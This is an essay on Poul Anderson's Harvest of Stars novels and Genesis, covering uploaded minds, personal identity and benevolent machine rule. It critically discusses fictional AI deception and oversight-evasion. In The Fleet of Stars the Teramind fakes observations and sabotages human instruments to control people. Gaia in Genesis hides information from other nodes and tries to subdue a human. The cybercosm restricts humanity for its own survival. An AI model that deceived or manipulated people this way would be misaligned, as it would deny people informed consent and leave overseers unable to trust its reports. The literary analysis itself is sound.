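# Poul Anderson's machine-mind fiction and its influence on transhumanist and AI-risk thought

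## The machine minds in Anderson's fiction

Poul Anderson (1926–2001) was an American science-fiction and fantasy writer who had a degree in physics, wrote around 85 novels and won seven Hugo awards. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Anderson, Poul* describes his outlook as a romantic libertarian individualism, most comfortable far from any large city. Between 1993 and 2000 he wrote five novels that tested this outlook against a hard case, in which machines become cleverer than people and are also kind. In these novels people copy their minds into computers, a benevolent network of machines comes to run the solar system, and much later a community of machine minds spreads across the galaxy.

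Anderson's Harvest of Stars novels appeared while other writers were still settling the vocabulary. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used *Singularity* for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. People might reach it by building a separate artificial mind or by *intelligence amplification*, raising human intelligence by joining people to computers. *Transhumanism* is the movement that favours using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities, and the Extropians were an early group within it. Most writers now call a mind copied from a brain into a computer an *upload*, but Anderson calls it a *download* in these novels. His downloads are characters who talk, make plans and can run a company.

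### Two early stories

Anderson had been writing about related ideas for thirty years by then. "Kings Who Die" ran in the magazine *If* in March 1962, and Author Wars' bibliographical page *Kings Who Die* lists several reprints, including one in Anderson's collection *Seven Conquests* (1969). The story features a direct link between a human brain and a computer, a plain case of intelligence amplification. However, the linked brain is still a single living brain and dies with its owner.

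"Goat Song" (1972), which won both the Hugo and the Nebula for best novelette, retells the myth of Orpheus. A computer called SUM orders everyone's life, except in a lawless wild country outside its control. SUM also keeps a record of each person's life, from which it could in theory restore the dead in new bodies. According to the plot summary in Black Gate's *Golden Age of Science Fiction*, SUM puts off that resurrection to the far future. The narrator, a singer whose lover has died, wins a meeting with SUM through the woman who acts as its human go-between, and asks for his lover back at once. SUM agrees, provided that he does not look behind him on the way out. He looks back, she returns to the memory banks, and he begins raising a rebellion that ends in his own death.

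Anderson traced the idea to a writers' conference in 1966, where he watched Harlan Ellison write "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", another story about people whom a computer keeps in existence. He later asked Ellison's permission to use something similar. He recalled the notion of stored personalities as "pretty new at the time". From the Heart of Europe's *Goat Song, by Poul Anderson* disputes that it was new, citing Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* and Jack Vance's *To Live Forever*, both from 1956. Anderson did not invent the stored mind, but his description of the idea, in which people wait as data to be revived in virtual reality or in new bodies, closely matches what he did with it in the 1990s.

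### Guthrie, Fireball and the Avantists

Anson Guthrie, the hero of *Harvest of Stars* (1993), has died before the main story starts, but a download of his mind still directs the company he founded, Fireball Enterprises. Fireball made spaceflight cheap enough for people to settle the solar system. Publishers Weekly describes its creed as nearly libertarian. Its enemies, the Avantists, run North America as a police state, on a doctrine that predicts a transcendent future for humanity. They have captured a second download of Guthrie, which Fireball made to travel with a space probe, and have reprogrammed it to serve them. Kyra Davis, a Fireball pilot, has to smuggle the loyal download out of the country.

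The pair reach the Moon, home of the Lunarians, whom genetic engineers adapted to lunar gravity because ordinary women could not carry a pregnancy to term there. The Lunarians have their own aristocracy and little patience with Earth. With their help, Guthrie sets off the revolt against the Avantists and then leads his followers out of the solar system, which Publishers Weekly found bizarre. According to *Harvest of Stars* (2026), a post on Poul Anderson Appreciation, a blog that has worked through the novels page by page, the ordinary humans settle Demeter, a planet of Alpha Centauri that a collision will destroy in about a thousand years. The Lunarians settle the nearby asteroids.

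In *Harvest of Stars*, artificial intelligences on Earth begin to fuse with human minds. Kirkus Reviews, which otherwise thought the book bloated, noted the irony that the Avantists, the novel's tyrants, had predicted this transcendence. The novelist John C. Wright, who says he copied as much of the book as he dared into his own *The Golden Age*, recommends it as a picture of a world on the brink of the "singularity" and calls its villains transhumanists.

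### The cybercosm and its subjects

*The Stars Are Also Fire* (1994) tells two stories in alternating chapters. The earlier one follows Guthrie's granddaughter Dagny Beynac, mother of the first Lunarians, through the Moon's struggle for independence. The later one is set centuries after her death, when machines govern. The Lunarian noblewoman Lilisaire hires the space pilot Ian Kenmuir and the activist Aleka Kame to find something Beynac's sons discovered and the machines have since hidden. It turns out to be Proserpina, a distant asteroid rich enough in metal for Lunarians to live on.

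The machines reached this position without a war of conquest. A character in the third book recounts that people developed conscious AI, which then developed itself further. A human government, the World Federation, still exists in name and has its own police. Venator, the agent who hunts Kenmuir and Kame, later denies that the machines control the Federation. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Multiverses* (2026) rejects this denial based on the text of the third book, and the denial is hard to believe.

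Anderson arranges his machine minds in layers. A *sophotect* is a single conscious artificial intelligence that was never human and works in the world through robot bodies. Sophotects and their machines link together to form the *cybercosm*, a self-aware network whose members are also individually conscious. The *Teramind* is the highest intelligence within the network. McGath, in *The Stars are Also Fire*, describes it as "arising out of the cybercosm", which seems right, since it grew from the system and nobody installed it as a ruler. Reviewers have had trouble distinguishing these layers. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Harvest the Fire* uses "Teramind" for the whole aggregate of machines, and Grossberg and Varga, in *Space exploration, A.I. and freedom*, call the governing network the "Overmind". Anderson is partly responsible for the confusion, because his minds have no firm boundaries.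 The central intelligence can speak to someone through one "aspect" of itself while the rest does other things.

*Derring-Do on the Moon and Beyond* (2017), a short review of the third book, explains that the cybercosm can also store the digital version of a human being, who then becomes part of it. In the second novel, Venator is a living man whose mind has a computer link, much as in "Kings Who Die". By the third, he has died and the cybercosm has absorbed his download. When it needs a detective, it separates him out again, puts him in a box with eyestalks and sends him to the Moon.

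Life under this system is pleasant for most people. In *Harvest the Fire* (1995), Venator lists the evils that have disappeared: war, poverty, famine, rampant crime, forced drudgery, and death before the age of a hundred. People travel where they like and enjoy wide personal freedom. Those who want company or adventure can visit a quivira, a virtual-reality machine, which one character uses to interview a simulated Jorge Luis Borges. A contemporary reviewer of the series' first novel, *Harvest of Stars*, notes, however, that in Anderson's future computers take over intellectual work as machines took over physical labour, so the remaining jobs are few and mostly meaningless. Only humans willing to become half machine have a real part in civilisation. The reviewer adds that Anderson does not expect many complaints, because he regards his own love of risk and wilderness as a minority taste.

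One of the minority is Jesse Nicol, the hero of *Harvest the Fire*, a pilot who wants to be a poet but finds nothing left to write about. He complains that artists have produced only variations on old forms for centuries. He finds a way out by taking part in a hijacking. The Lunarians have colonised Proserpina but are running short of antimatter, their source of energy. The Federation has stopped making it because its stockpile covers every need it can foresee in a stable economy. One large shipment would let the colonists build their own factory, but Venator, speaking for the Federation, sees no reason to give it to them. A group of Lunarians therefore plans to hijack a cargo and tricks Nicol into flying for them. He discovers the trick but joins them anyway.

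In *The Fleet of Stars* (1997), the cybercosm now rules Earth, the Moon and Mars, while the people who left live beyond its reach on the planets Amaterasu, Isis and Hestia. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *A Summary Of Part Of A Complicated History* (2026) describes how downloaded minds supervise the work of making a barren world habitable, after which human personalities move into newly grown bodies and live there. Guthrie has a living body again. When word arrives that the Teramind is suppressing an astronomical discovery, he stays at home and sends a download of himself to investigate. The download uncovers a deception.

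Hibbert (1998) observed that the background population in *The Fleet of Stars*, the last volume, seems satisfied with being quietly managed. The rebels in all three later books are a few restless people and the Lunarians, who were never suited to crowds or government.

### Genesis

Anderson first published *Genesis* as a novella in 1995, in an anthology edited by the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, and expanded it into a novel in 2000. The novel won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award the following year, the only major science-fiction award that any of his novels received, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The story is unrelated to Guthrie's. It begins with a brisk history of technology that continues just past the present, to AI systems that improve AI, soon without any human input.

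In *Genesis* (2000), Christian Brannock, an astronaut who has spent his career exploring the solar system, has his personality uploaded near the end of his life so that he can go on to the stars. Laurinda Ashcroft lives about two centuries later, with an ice age approaching, and works as the human interface to Terra Central, the supercomputer that manages Earth. She reads Shakespeare and Jane Austen to hold on to the humanity she might otherwise lose in her work. According to Publishers Weekly, she eventually merges with the machine, and over millions of years Terra Central becomes part of Gaia, the intelligence that watches over the planet.

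Machines guard Earth against asteroids and the radiation of exploding stars, and when necessary they build a shield larger than the planet out of interplanetary matter. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2016) highlights the episode in which another star passes close to the Sun. The machines spend a million years preparing for it and three million repairing the damage. Later they stop correcting the climate and only observe how life adapts, and at some point in this history humanity dies out.

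Gaia is one of many millions of *nodes*. Anderson defines a node as "a local complex of organisms, machines, and their interrelationships". The organisms are units that maintain themselves, reproduce at need and have some degree of consciousness, though they contain hardly any carbon compounds. A node that reaches a new part of the galaxy reproduces there. It can be as many minds as it chooses. It sends these minds out in whatever bodies they require and reabsorbs them and their experiences when they have finished. A single mind can also divide itself into aspects that argue like separate people until it reunites them. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Poul Anderson's Two AI Future Histories* (2017) lists the levels in order: aspects within minds, minds within nodes, and nodes within a galactic brain.

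The galactic brain is barely awake. It consists of the nodes' continuous communication with one another, and because no signal travels faster than light, a single thought may take it millions of years. Each node keeps its own character. Chance and different surroundings make the nodes less alike than human beings are, so they can disagree.

In *Genesis*, the ageing Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. The machine mind Gaia is inclined to let that happen, and her reports seem to have gaps. Alpha, the nearest of the other nodes, sends a lesser mind named Wayfarer to find out whether the planet is worth rescuing. Kirkus Reviews' notice of the novel shows how Anderson uses the minds' ability to divide. Wayfarer carries one of the many copies of Christian Brannock. While Wayfarer talks with Gaia, one version of Brannock explores Earth in a robot body. Another, who goes by Christian, takes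 human form in Gaia's simulated histories, where a revived Laurinda becomes his guide and then his lover. Between them they learn what Gaia has been hiding, including a new human race she has created on Earth.

### Where the two futures part

The Harvest of Stars books and *Genesis* both contain copied people and machines far beyond human understanding, but they differ mainly in who can leave for the stars. In the Harvest of Stars books, living humans make the journey in suspended animation, with downloads for company, or grow new bodies at the far end. They become less important at home but flourish elsewhere. In *Genesis*, the journey is too long for living humans, and only machines can make it. McCarn writes in *GMRC Review* that humans must cease to be physically human to go. *Poul Anderson's Future Histories* (2012), from Poul Anderson Appreciation, lists the practical reasons Anderson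 gives. A machine mind needs no life support, suffers less from radiation, and can switch itself off for a few centuries or pass the time with mathematics.

The machines differ as well. Those of the solar system in the first future discover that every new phenomenon fits their complete theory of physics, so they lose interest in the outside universe and turn to their own thoughts. The nodes of *Genesis* enjoy abstractions just as much but go on exploring. The second Harvest of Stars novel complicates this contrast. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015), its sophotects plan to spread between galaxies and outlive the stars, drawing energy from decaying black holes if the universe runs down, or fitting an infinity of thoughts into its last moments if it collapses. Perhaps Anderson changed his mind between volumes, or perhaps a mind can lose its curiosity about the universe and still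 want to survive it.

The change also affects who takes part in the conflict. Guthrie and the Lunarians can oppose the cybercosm because they have bases outside its control. By the time of *Genesis*, no human is in a position to oppose anyone, and machines argue among themselves about what should become of humanity.

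## Uploaded people: identity, copying and control

Guthrie, Venator and Christian Brannock all outlive their bodies in these novels, if a copy of a man's mind is still the man. On one view, a person is the organisation of a mind, its memories and habits of thought, so anything that faithfully preserves that organisation preserves the person, and uploading is a way of surviving. On the other view, a download is somebody new. He may be conscious and may deserve the dead man's name and even his job, but he is a successor, and without a body he lacks part of what made his predecessor's life worth having. Anderson's plots depend on the first view being at least half true, though his characters keep drifting towards the second.

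### Moravec's operation

The roboticist Hans Moravec, on whose ideas Anderson drew, made the best-known case for survival in *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from that book, he worries that people who live for aeons may spend them listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He argues that moving the brain into a robot body would not help, because the brain would still limit them. The mind would have to leave the brain, and he describes an operation for doing this.

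The patient stays awake throughout the procedure. A robot surgeon opens his skull and places on the brain a hand fitted with microscopic instruments, which map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that simulates that layer of tissue, runs it on a nearby computer, and adjusts it until its signals match the original's almost perfectly. The patient then gets a button that, while he holds it down, makes electrodes override the real tissue and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. He presses and releases it until he is satisfied that he feels no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells, and repeats the process layer by layer until the skull is empty. The abandoned body dies in spasms, and the patient opens his eyes in a new body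 of the style he chose.

Because the replacement is gradual, the patient never loses his train of thought, and it is hard to name the moment at which he could have died. But the button test shows only that the simulation is accurate, not that accuracy is enough for survival. The remaining neurons receive the same signals that the missing tissue would have sent, so the patient would report no change even if a stranger were replacing him a layer at a time. *Mind Children* addresses survival with a separate argument, for what Moravec calls pattern identity. He argues that a living body replaces its material all the time without becoming another person, so the person must be the pattern. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a person is a particular set of atoms, but it leaves open how much the pattern itself may change, as it does when someone forgets a language.

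Moravec expects that uploaded people could think a thousand times faster, and that one of their first changes to their own minds would be to postpone boredom so that they could use the extra time. They could run as several copies at once and keep backups against accidents, losing only what had happened since the last backup. They could also merge the memories of different copies, or of different people. Eventually, he thinks, most of what anyone remembers will have happened to someone else, and ideas of life, death and identity will lose their present meaning. This seems an odd conclusion for an argument about survival, since someone who uploaded to save himself might fairly ask what he had gained.

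Moravec also estimated the computing power required. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each renewed ten times a second, and the vision programs of the day needed at least 100 instructions to produce one of them, which makes a billion instructions a second. He multiplied this by 10,000, a compromise between the brain's advantage over the retina in neurons (1,000 times) and in volume (100,000 times), and reached 10 trillion. A good graphics card now exceeds that, but the necessary brain scan is still missing. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published in *Nature* a wiring map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly half a billion synapses, together with recordings of activity in some 75,000 of its neurons. A human brain has over a million times that volume. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli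 and colleagues, says an emulation requires the ability to record a brain's activity, map its structure and build a model that runs. All three capabilities are a long way from reproducing a particular person's memories.

### What a download loses

Anderson's procedure is less reassuring than Moravec's because it isn't gradual. While Guthrie was alive, engineers built an artificial neural network as an exact analogue of his brain, sent nanoscanners through his nervous system and programmed the network from the readings. As Poul Anderson Appreciation's *The Neural Network* (2021) points out, the download then visited Guthrie on his deathbed and remembers doing so. The philosopher Derek Parfit had used almost the same scene in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where a man with a failing heart talks to a healthy replica of himself, made by a scanner that did not destroy the original. Parfit argued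 that the replica gives the dying man nearly everything worth wanting from survival, whether or not we call them the same person, though most people in the dying man's position would probably still feel that they were about to die.

When the download first calls on Guthrie's granddaughter Dagny Beynac in a borrowed robot, she asks herself what a mind, a self or a soul is. She has already reasoned that if there is no disembodied soul, a mind has a material basis and someone could build one. Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Past And Future* (2021) takes this as the premise of the whole series, in which memories and a sense of identity can pass into a network or a newly grown body without any unique immaterial soul. Anderson therefore does not seriously dispute in these novels that a download is conscious, but he does raise doubts about the body.

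In *Harvest the Fire*, Venator asks the Lunarian Lirion whether his people have no inner resources, and Lirion retorts that abstractions may suit a machine but are no life for living creatures. In *The Fleet of Stars*, the spaceman Fenn remembers wind in a sail and decides that "the only meaning the universe has comes from whatever is alive". Chuan, a man who serves as an interface between humans and machines, argues the opposite to Fenn. He says that a highly evolved machine mind is "pure mind", with desires that do not come from instinct, and that it has attained what the Buddha, Plato and Jesus could only talk about. According to Poul Anderson Appreciation, Chuan is telling Fenn an enormous lie during this conversation.

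Those speeches contrast machines with living creatures in general, and the downloads apply the contrast to themselves through their choices. Guthrie takes a living body again when he can get one, and Beynac's download asks to die. Yet Anderson's narration does not treat a download as less than a person. When Guthrie's download regains consciousness after the long voyage to the solar system, the chapter opens "GUTHRIE WOKE", according to Poul Anderson Appreciation's *Guthrie's Journey* (2026). The novel's final chapter consists only of the words "FENN WOKE", and Fenn wakes in a new body of flesh. Anderson uses the same verb for both men, though Publishers Weekly's *Fleet of Stars* describes Guthrie as a personality stored in a spaceship's computer.

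### The two Guthries

The copy of Guthrie that the Avantists captured and reprogrammed is a harder case for both views than the deathbed case. Before the Avantists altered him, the two downloads had the same origin and the same claim to be Guthrie. Anyone who thinks a faithful copy is the person has to accept that both were Guthrie, or that copying had produced two men with one past. That conclusion is strange but manageable, and Moravec cheerfully accepts it for a traveller whose original stays active while his copy explores a neutron star.

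The alteration makes it hard to say whether the captured download is still Guthrie. He has Guthrie's past but now accepts the doctrine that Guthrie opposed. If memory determines identity, he is Guthrie, forcibly converted, and the loyal download who sets out to defeat him is fighting a victim. But if identity depends on convictions, the Avantists destroyed one Guthrie and left an impostor with his memories. Pattern identity doesn't settle the question, because memories and convictions are both parts of the pattern and the theory has no rule for weighing them.

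Reviewers of *Harvest of Stars* have taken sides on whether the downloads are Guthrie without arguing the point. The American Spectator's *Harvesting Assumptions and Stars* speaks of a "good Guthrie" and a "bad Guthrie", which gives both downloads the name. Greg Costikyan, in Reason's *Escape from Earth*, calls the head of Fireball "a dead man whose mind has been downloaded", and John C. Wright sees a ghost duelling with his own evil double. If Guthrie is dead, neither machine is Guthrie, and the question is which heir should run the company. The loyal download has the better claim because he carries on the founder's purposes. This view is simpler, but it makes the prisoner a separate person, whom the Avantists have wronged in his own right, and destroying him to save Fireball means killing someone who never agreed to any of it. One blogger's review (2017) connects the novel with the philosopher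 Peter Cave's puzzle about whether it would be murder, suicide or no crime at all if a person or his duplicate killed the other.

Fireball's employees cannot wait for an answer. According to Publishers Weekly, the Avantists use their copy to issue false orders and force a crisis. The copy can impersonate Guthrie almost perfectly, since he can answer any question that only Guthrie could. Backups therefore look less attractive here than in Moravec's article, where enough scattered copies make permanent death very unlikely, because an enemy can steal any copy of Guthrie. A police state has to frighten or persuade a living prisoner, but it can edit a download's mind to change what he wants. Moravec treats editing one's own mind as routine maintenance, but someone else could use the same technique on it. Asking the victim afterwards would not help, since he would presumably endorse what his captors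 did.

### Beynac's retirement and Venator's assignment

Dagny Beynac wants to retire from public life, but the Moon still needs her advice, so she makes a download of herself to take over. Poul Anderson Appreciation describes the download working tirelessly to prevent a war, first by helping to buy out settlers who would rather leave than live under Lunarian lords. When Beynac's son Brandir considers seizing the Federation's helium works, the download suggests that he offer ships and robots in exchange. The arrangement lets Beynac retire only if the download is her successor rather than Beynac herself.

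The download wants to be wiped when her task is done, but her son only switches her off. Many years later, as Poul Anderson Appreciation (2015) tells it, she wakes confused, answers a question, and is finally wiped. The blog compares this with Anderson's fantasy *The Broken Sword*, whose hero raises his dead father and brothers from their burial mound to question them. The comparison is apt because a download who wants to die depends on whoever controls her, and a son who cannot bear to lose his mother twice may leave her where strangers can wake her.

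Venator, in *Harvest the Fire*, has even less independence. *Derring-Do on the Moon and Beyond* calls him a "(temporarily) downloaded person". Hidden in a cupboard, he watches the conspirators meet, but Lirion catches him before he can report. If all had gone well, his memories would have gone back into the larger mind and the separate Venator would have ended. His memories would continue, so this is hard to call death, but it would be a peculiar kind of survival. Something similar happens to Brannock in *Genesis*. Poul Anderson Appreciation (2016) recounts that his upload spends seven hundred years on a distant planet with a greater machine mind, which then incorporates him. Moravec's merged memories likewise preserve what a person remembered but not the separate person.

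### Copied workers

In "If Uploads Come First" (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asks what employers would do if they could call up an upload like Venator whenever they wanted one. He supposes that people learn to copy brains before they learn to build artificial minds from scratch. A trained upload can then be duplicated for the price of the hardware. As long as an upload earns more than it costs to run, somebody profits by making another, so the number of workers grows until wages fall close to the running cost. Very productive people who do not mind copying themselves come to dominate this labour force. Hanson also worked out a design for an upload with a human-shaped body seven millimetres tall, which would think and move about 260 times as fast as we do.

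*The Age of Em* (2016) extends the argument to a society of emulated people, most of them copied from perhaps a few hundred originals. Many are what Hanson calls spurs, copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then end or retire. Venator does a similar job, but his memories are meant to return to the cybercosm, whereas a spur's experience is normally lost to the worker who sent it.

Anderson shows little interest in these economics. Fireball stops at two Guthries instead of copying him thousands of times to staff its offices. In the later books sophotects do the work, so a copied human has little commercial value and Hanson's starting assumption does not hold. There is no sign that Hanson took the idea from Anderson, despite the likeness between Venator and a spur. *The Age of Em* mentions earlier science fiction about emulated minds, including Arthur C. Clarke's and Greg Egan's,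 but does not appear to cite Anderson's.

### The people in Gaia's histories

The simulated Borges in *Harvest the Fire* raises a smaller version of the problem that dominates *Genesis*. The cybercosm synthesises him from its databases. He talks well and gives his interviewer, Jesse Nicol, a signed book, which Nicol finds heartbreaking. Poul Anderson Appreciation observes that Anderson never makes clear whether this Borges is briefly conscious. If he is, the end of the interview is a serious matter for him.

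In *Genesis*, nodes fabricate living things to watch how they develop, according to Poul Anderson Appreciation, and Gaia does this with human history. She simulates past periods and histories that never happened, in such detail that the inhabitants are conscious and live through their world's wars and bereavements. Brannock and Laurinda visit an alternative York, where the failure of rockets hints that the world is artificial, but Poul Anderson Appreciation notes that its people have no way to work this out and that Gaia may switch them off at any moment.

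The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of harm "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that creates vast numbers of detailed simulated people to understand human psychology. It puts them in artificial environments, studies their reactions, and deletes them when it has nothing more to learn from them, much as a laboratory disposes of rats. The AI need not be cruel, and its outward behaviour could be impeccable because the victims exist only inside the computer.

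Gaia's histories fit the description closely, and Anderson published first, but this too counts only as resemblance. Neither *Superintelligence* nor the 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation that Bostrom wrote with Anders Sandberg appears to cite him. Bostrom could also have reached the subject through his own 2003 argument about "ancestor simulations", in which an advanced civilisation reruns its past with conscious inhabitants.

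The people in Gaia's histories have bodies, as far as they can tell, and they get hungry and fall in love, so the complaint that a download has lost its body does not excuse her treatment of them. To deny that she can wrong them, one would have to hold that no computation can be conscious, and Anderson assumes otherwise in his novels from Guthrie onwards. A better defence is that many of these people have lives worth living and would not exist if Gaia did not run their histories. That may justify starting a history, but it does not justify stopping one because she has learned enough from it.

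## Benevolent machine rule and human freedom

Gaia's simulated people are entirely in her power, and most of them never learn it. The living people under the cybercosm are much better off. McGath describes a network of machines that abhors violence, seeks the best for mankind and lets people feel free, but will not allow any venture that would put humans beyond its reach. He thought Anderson had set liberty against totalitarianism at its best. The cybercosm is harder to object to than the Avantists' police state, because a critic has to say what people are missing when they are safe, prosperous and free to do nearly anything they like.

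### The case for the cybercosm

Venator makes a serious argument for machine rule by listing the evils that have vanished, including war, famine and early death. Anyone who wants human government back has to reckon with the people whom new wars and famines would kill, most of whom would never have asked to take that risk.

According to Hibbert, the cybercosm argues that the limits let very different communities live together peacefully without outgrowing the available resources. Ordinary humans share the solar system with Lunarians, with *metamorphs* (people whose ancestors were genetically engineered for work, war or pleasure) and with the Keiki Moana, seals with enhanced intelligence who live alongside a human community. Lunarians do best in small groups, far apart. Human immigrants have already crowded many of them off the Moon, and the Lunarians of Mars fear the same will happen there.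 Ordinary humans presumably outnumber everyone else, so a majority vote would not protect the smaller peoples, though a guardian that belongs to none of these groups might.

Refusing to pay for people to leave is not obviously tyrannical either. Costikyan points out that nobody could ever ship goods or passengers between stars cost-effectively, so the solar system gains nothing tangible from settling other stars. In *Harvest of Stars*, Guthrie has to persuade everyone else to spend resources on a journey that cannot benefit them, and an elected parliament might well say no. The antimatter that the Lunarians hijack in *Harvest the Fire* is also a safety concern. One gram of it releases about as much energy as 43,000 tons of TNT when it meets ordinary matter, so any government would want some say over a colony that planned to make its own antimatter.

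Near the end of *The Stars Are Also Fire*, the cybercosm turns out to have a different kind of reason for restricting people. It expects free humans and downloads to spread life from star to star until the last star burns out. The machine minds hope to outlast the stars, and they judge that a universe full of organic life would be too unpredictable for their plans. This is the weakest part of their case, because it is hard to see why minds that can live between galaxies could not share the universe with people who live on planets. If the machines restrict people for the sake of their own survival, they also have a conflict of interest, which makes their assurances about peace and resources harder to trust.

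### The dissenters' reply

Anderson had stated his own view of freedom long before he invented the cybercosm. The Libertarian Futurist Society's *A Fourth of July treat* (2024) reprints a speech he gave at a science-fiction convention in Phoenix in March 1978. After promising to discuss the material basis of civilisation, he called freedom "the one thing which gives real meaning to all the rest". He said he valued easy travel less for its comfort than as a capability that lets people realise themselves fully. The cybercosm does well by that standard on the inner planets but badly beyond them.

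Some of the unhappiness in these novels comes from a lack of purpose. Jesse Nicol cannot find anything new to write, and John C. Wright calls the future of Anderson's Earth "over-comfortable". *Book Review of Genesis* (2007), a post on a personal blog, asks why people would need bravery, hard decisions or genius if machines could surpass anything they might achieve. But machines that obeyed every human order would cause the same problem, so this is not really an objection to machine rule. The problem may also be less serious than it looks, since people still play chess decades after computers became better at it.

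The complaint about control is harder to answer. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), defined freedom as the absence of domination. On his account, a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. The cybercosm's subjects are in this position. They do nearly everything they want, but only because the machines have not decided otherwise, and they cannot remove the machines. Kenmuir and Kame discover this in *The Stars Are Also Fire*. McGath notes that both are at first reasonably satisfied with the system and realise that something is wrong only when Venator hunts them for seeking information by legal means.

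The cybercosm could defend its rule by saying that most people do not mind it. Anderson regarded his love of risk as a minority taste, so the dissenters cannot claim to speak for everyone. But contentment is a poor substitute for consent when people do not know what they are accepting, and the machines control much of what people know.

### The hidden asteroid and the false discovery

Kirkus Reviews describes the secret in *The Stars Are Also Fire* only as an astronomical find from the earliest days of lunar colonisation, which the cybercosm and Beynac's own descendants shielded for centuries. The find is Proserpina, an asteroid where Lunarians can live beyond the machines' reach. Knowing about it endangers nobody, so the cybercosm cannot justify this secrecy as it might justify hiding instructions for making a weapon. Beynac's descendants helped conceal the asteroid, but unlike the cybercosm,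 they did not govern everyone who might want to go there.

The secret in *The Fleet of Stars* involves using the Sun as a lens. The Sun's gravity bends passing light, and a ray that grazes the Sun's edge turns through 1.75 seconds of arc. Dividing the Sun's radius by that angle (in radians) gives the distance at which such rays meet, about 550 times the Earth–Sun distance. An observatory at that distance can use the Sun to magnify only what lies directly behind the Sun. To study the centre of the galaxy, it has to be on the opposite side of the Sun, in the direction of the star Elnath in Taurus.

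According to *Subtler Wars, Part II* (2018), a post on Poul Anderson Appreciation, Fireball built the first of these observatories, which decayed after the company ended. The cybercosm replaced them with forty better ones, each run by a conscious machine. Human scientists used the data to map the universe until the data became unintelligible. The cybercosm said it did not understand the change either, and from then on it let only sophotects see the reports.

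The Lunarians of Proserpina collected everything already published and traced the anomalies to the observatory near Elnath. They spent years building their own lens, but a rock hit the ship carrying it, moving so fast that it must have come from outside the solar system. Decades later their second lens reached its orbit and failed because of a defect that inspectors should have caught before launch. The Proserpinans suspected small robot saboteurs. According to Kirkus Reviews (1997), news that includes the sabotage brings Guthrie's download back to the solar system.

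Reviews seem to disagree about what the machines were hiding. Hibbert writes of a hidden truth about the centre of the galaxy, while Publishers Weekly says that the "secret" is not a secret at all. Kirkus Reviews gives the fullest account, which reconciles them. Fenn, a young former policeman, raids a receiving station on Mars and takes data that seem to reveal ancient machine civilisations in distant space. Guthrie doubts this and organises his own raid on the lens's focus, where he finds proof that no such civilisations exist. The Teramind had planned the deception to control the humans in its charge. The secrecy probably made the data more convincing, since people tend to believe information they had to steal. People who thought that machines already controlled the galaxy would presumably also be less eager to settle it.

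Because there was no discovery, the cybercosm loses its best excuse. As Hibbert tells it, the machines say they are not hiding the observations, only studying them so that they can present them calmly once they understand them. That would be a reasonable policy for a real and startling discovery, and the rebels face a similar problem when they have to decide whether to publish data that they have no time to examine. The lie also led to a war, although the cybercosm's chief claim to rule is that it abolished war. Publishers Weekly mentions nearly thirty years of increasingly violent fighting, which began with rumours of the secret and ended with the deaths of two of the book's most likable characters.

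The Lunarians also lie. In *Harvest the Fire*, according to Kirkus Reviews, they fake a death so that Nicol believes he has killed a man and has no choice but to fly for them. Anderson evidently does not think only machines deceive. But Nicol finds out in time to choose a side, while the Teramind lies to everyone and controls nearly all the instruments that could expose the lie.

### Gaia's plan for Earth

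The early chapters of *Genesis* contain a more honest case of machine rule. The machines stop a human plan to hold off a coming ice age because, according to *Book Review of Genesis*, they believe it would use up resources needed against a larger cosmic disaster much later. The danger seems to be a denser region of interstellar gas, which the solar system will reach in about nine thousand years and take a hundred thousand to cross. The machines give their reasons, and Laurinda Ashcroft helps them persuade humanity to accept their longer plan. This is far better than anything the Teramind does with its lenses, but it is hard to know what the agreement is worth, because no human could independently check a forecast of that length.

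Later, the machines give people less chance to consent. Kirkus Reviews says that Gaia's subjects cannot make war even if they want to, which means she has taken away their choice. When Wayfarer arrives, Earth has only about a hundred thousand years left before the swelling Sun burns it, and Publishers Weekly describes Gaia as "strangely determined to let it perish".

Kirkus Reviews confirms that the new human race Gaia is hiding lives on the real Earth, not in one of her simulations. These people have no industry yet, and one of them takes the machines for gods and wizards. When Brannock learns about them, Gaia tries to subdue him. *Book Review* (2015), a hostile blog notice, says that she tries to kill him. Her plan condemns any of these people's descendants who survive until the Sun swells, and they have no idea that anyone could save them.

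Her reasons are hard to make out. Laurinda suggests that Gaia wants a "genuinely new form of society", and *Book Review* asks where she would put it if she lets the planet burn. A simulated society would not need Earth, but then it is unclear why she made living people. McCarn reads the novel as a story about a benevolent God who allows suffering, in which strife spurs progress and free will protects against despair. This helps explain why Gaia lets her people's histories go badly, but not why she hides them from the other nodes. The novel ends with Gaia waiting for the other nodes to judge her, but the humans on Earth have no part in the verdict.

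### What readers made of it

In 1994 a Publishers Weekly reviewer asked whether life under the cybercosm was a utopia or "comfortable slavery", and liked that Kenmuir and Kame are never as certain of the answer as Guthrie had been. Three years later the magazine called the machines' government in *The Fleet of Stars* a "benign despotism".

The Libertarian Futurist Society gave *The Stars Are Also Fire* its Prometheus Award for best novel in 1995. In the society's later appreciation of the book, Grossberg and Varga ask whether even benign machine rule is compatible with the human spirit or is "merely a new form of seductive tyranny". A libertarian prize was unlikely to go to a novel defending the cybercosm, but they praise Anderson for giving both sides doubts and humane intentions. Hibbert wrote in the society's newsletter in 1998 that *The Fleet of Stars* was also worthy of the prize. He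 describes its rebels as people who feel stifled, which is a milder complaint than tyranny.

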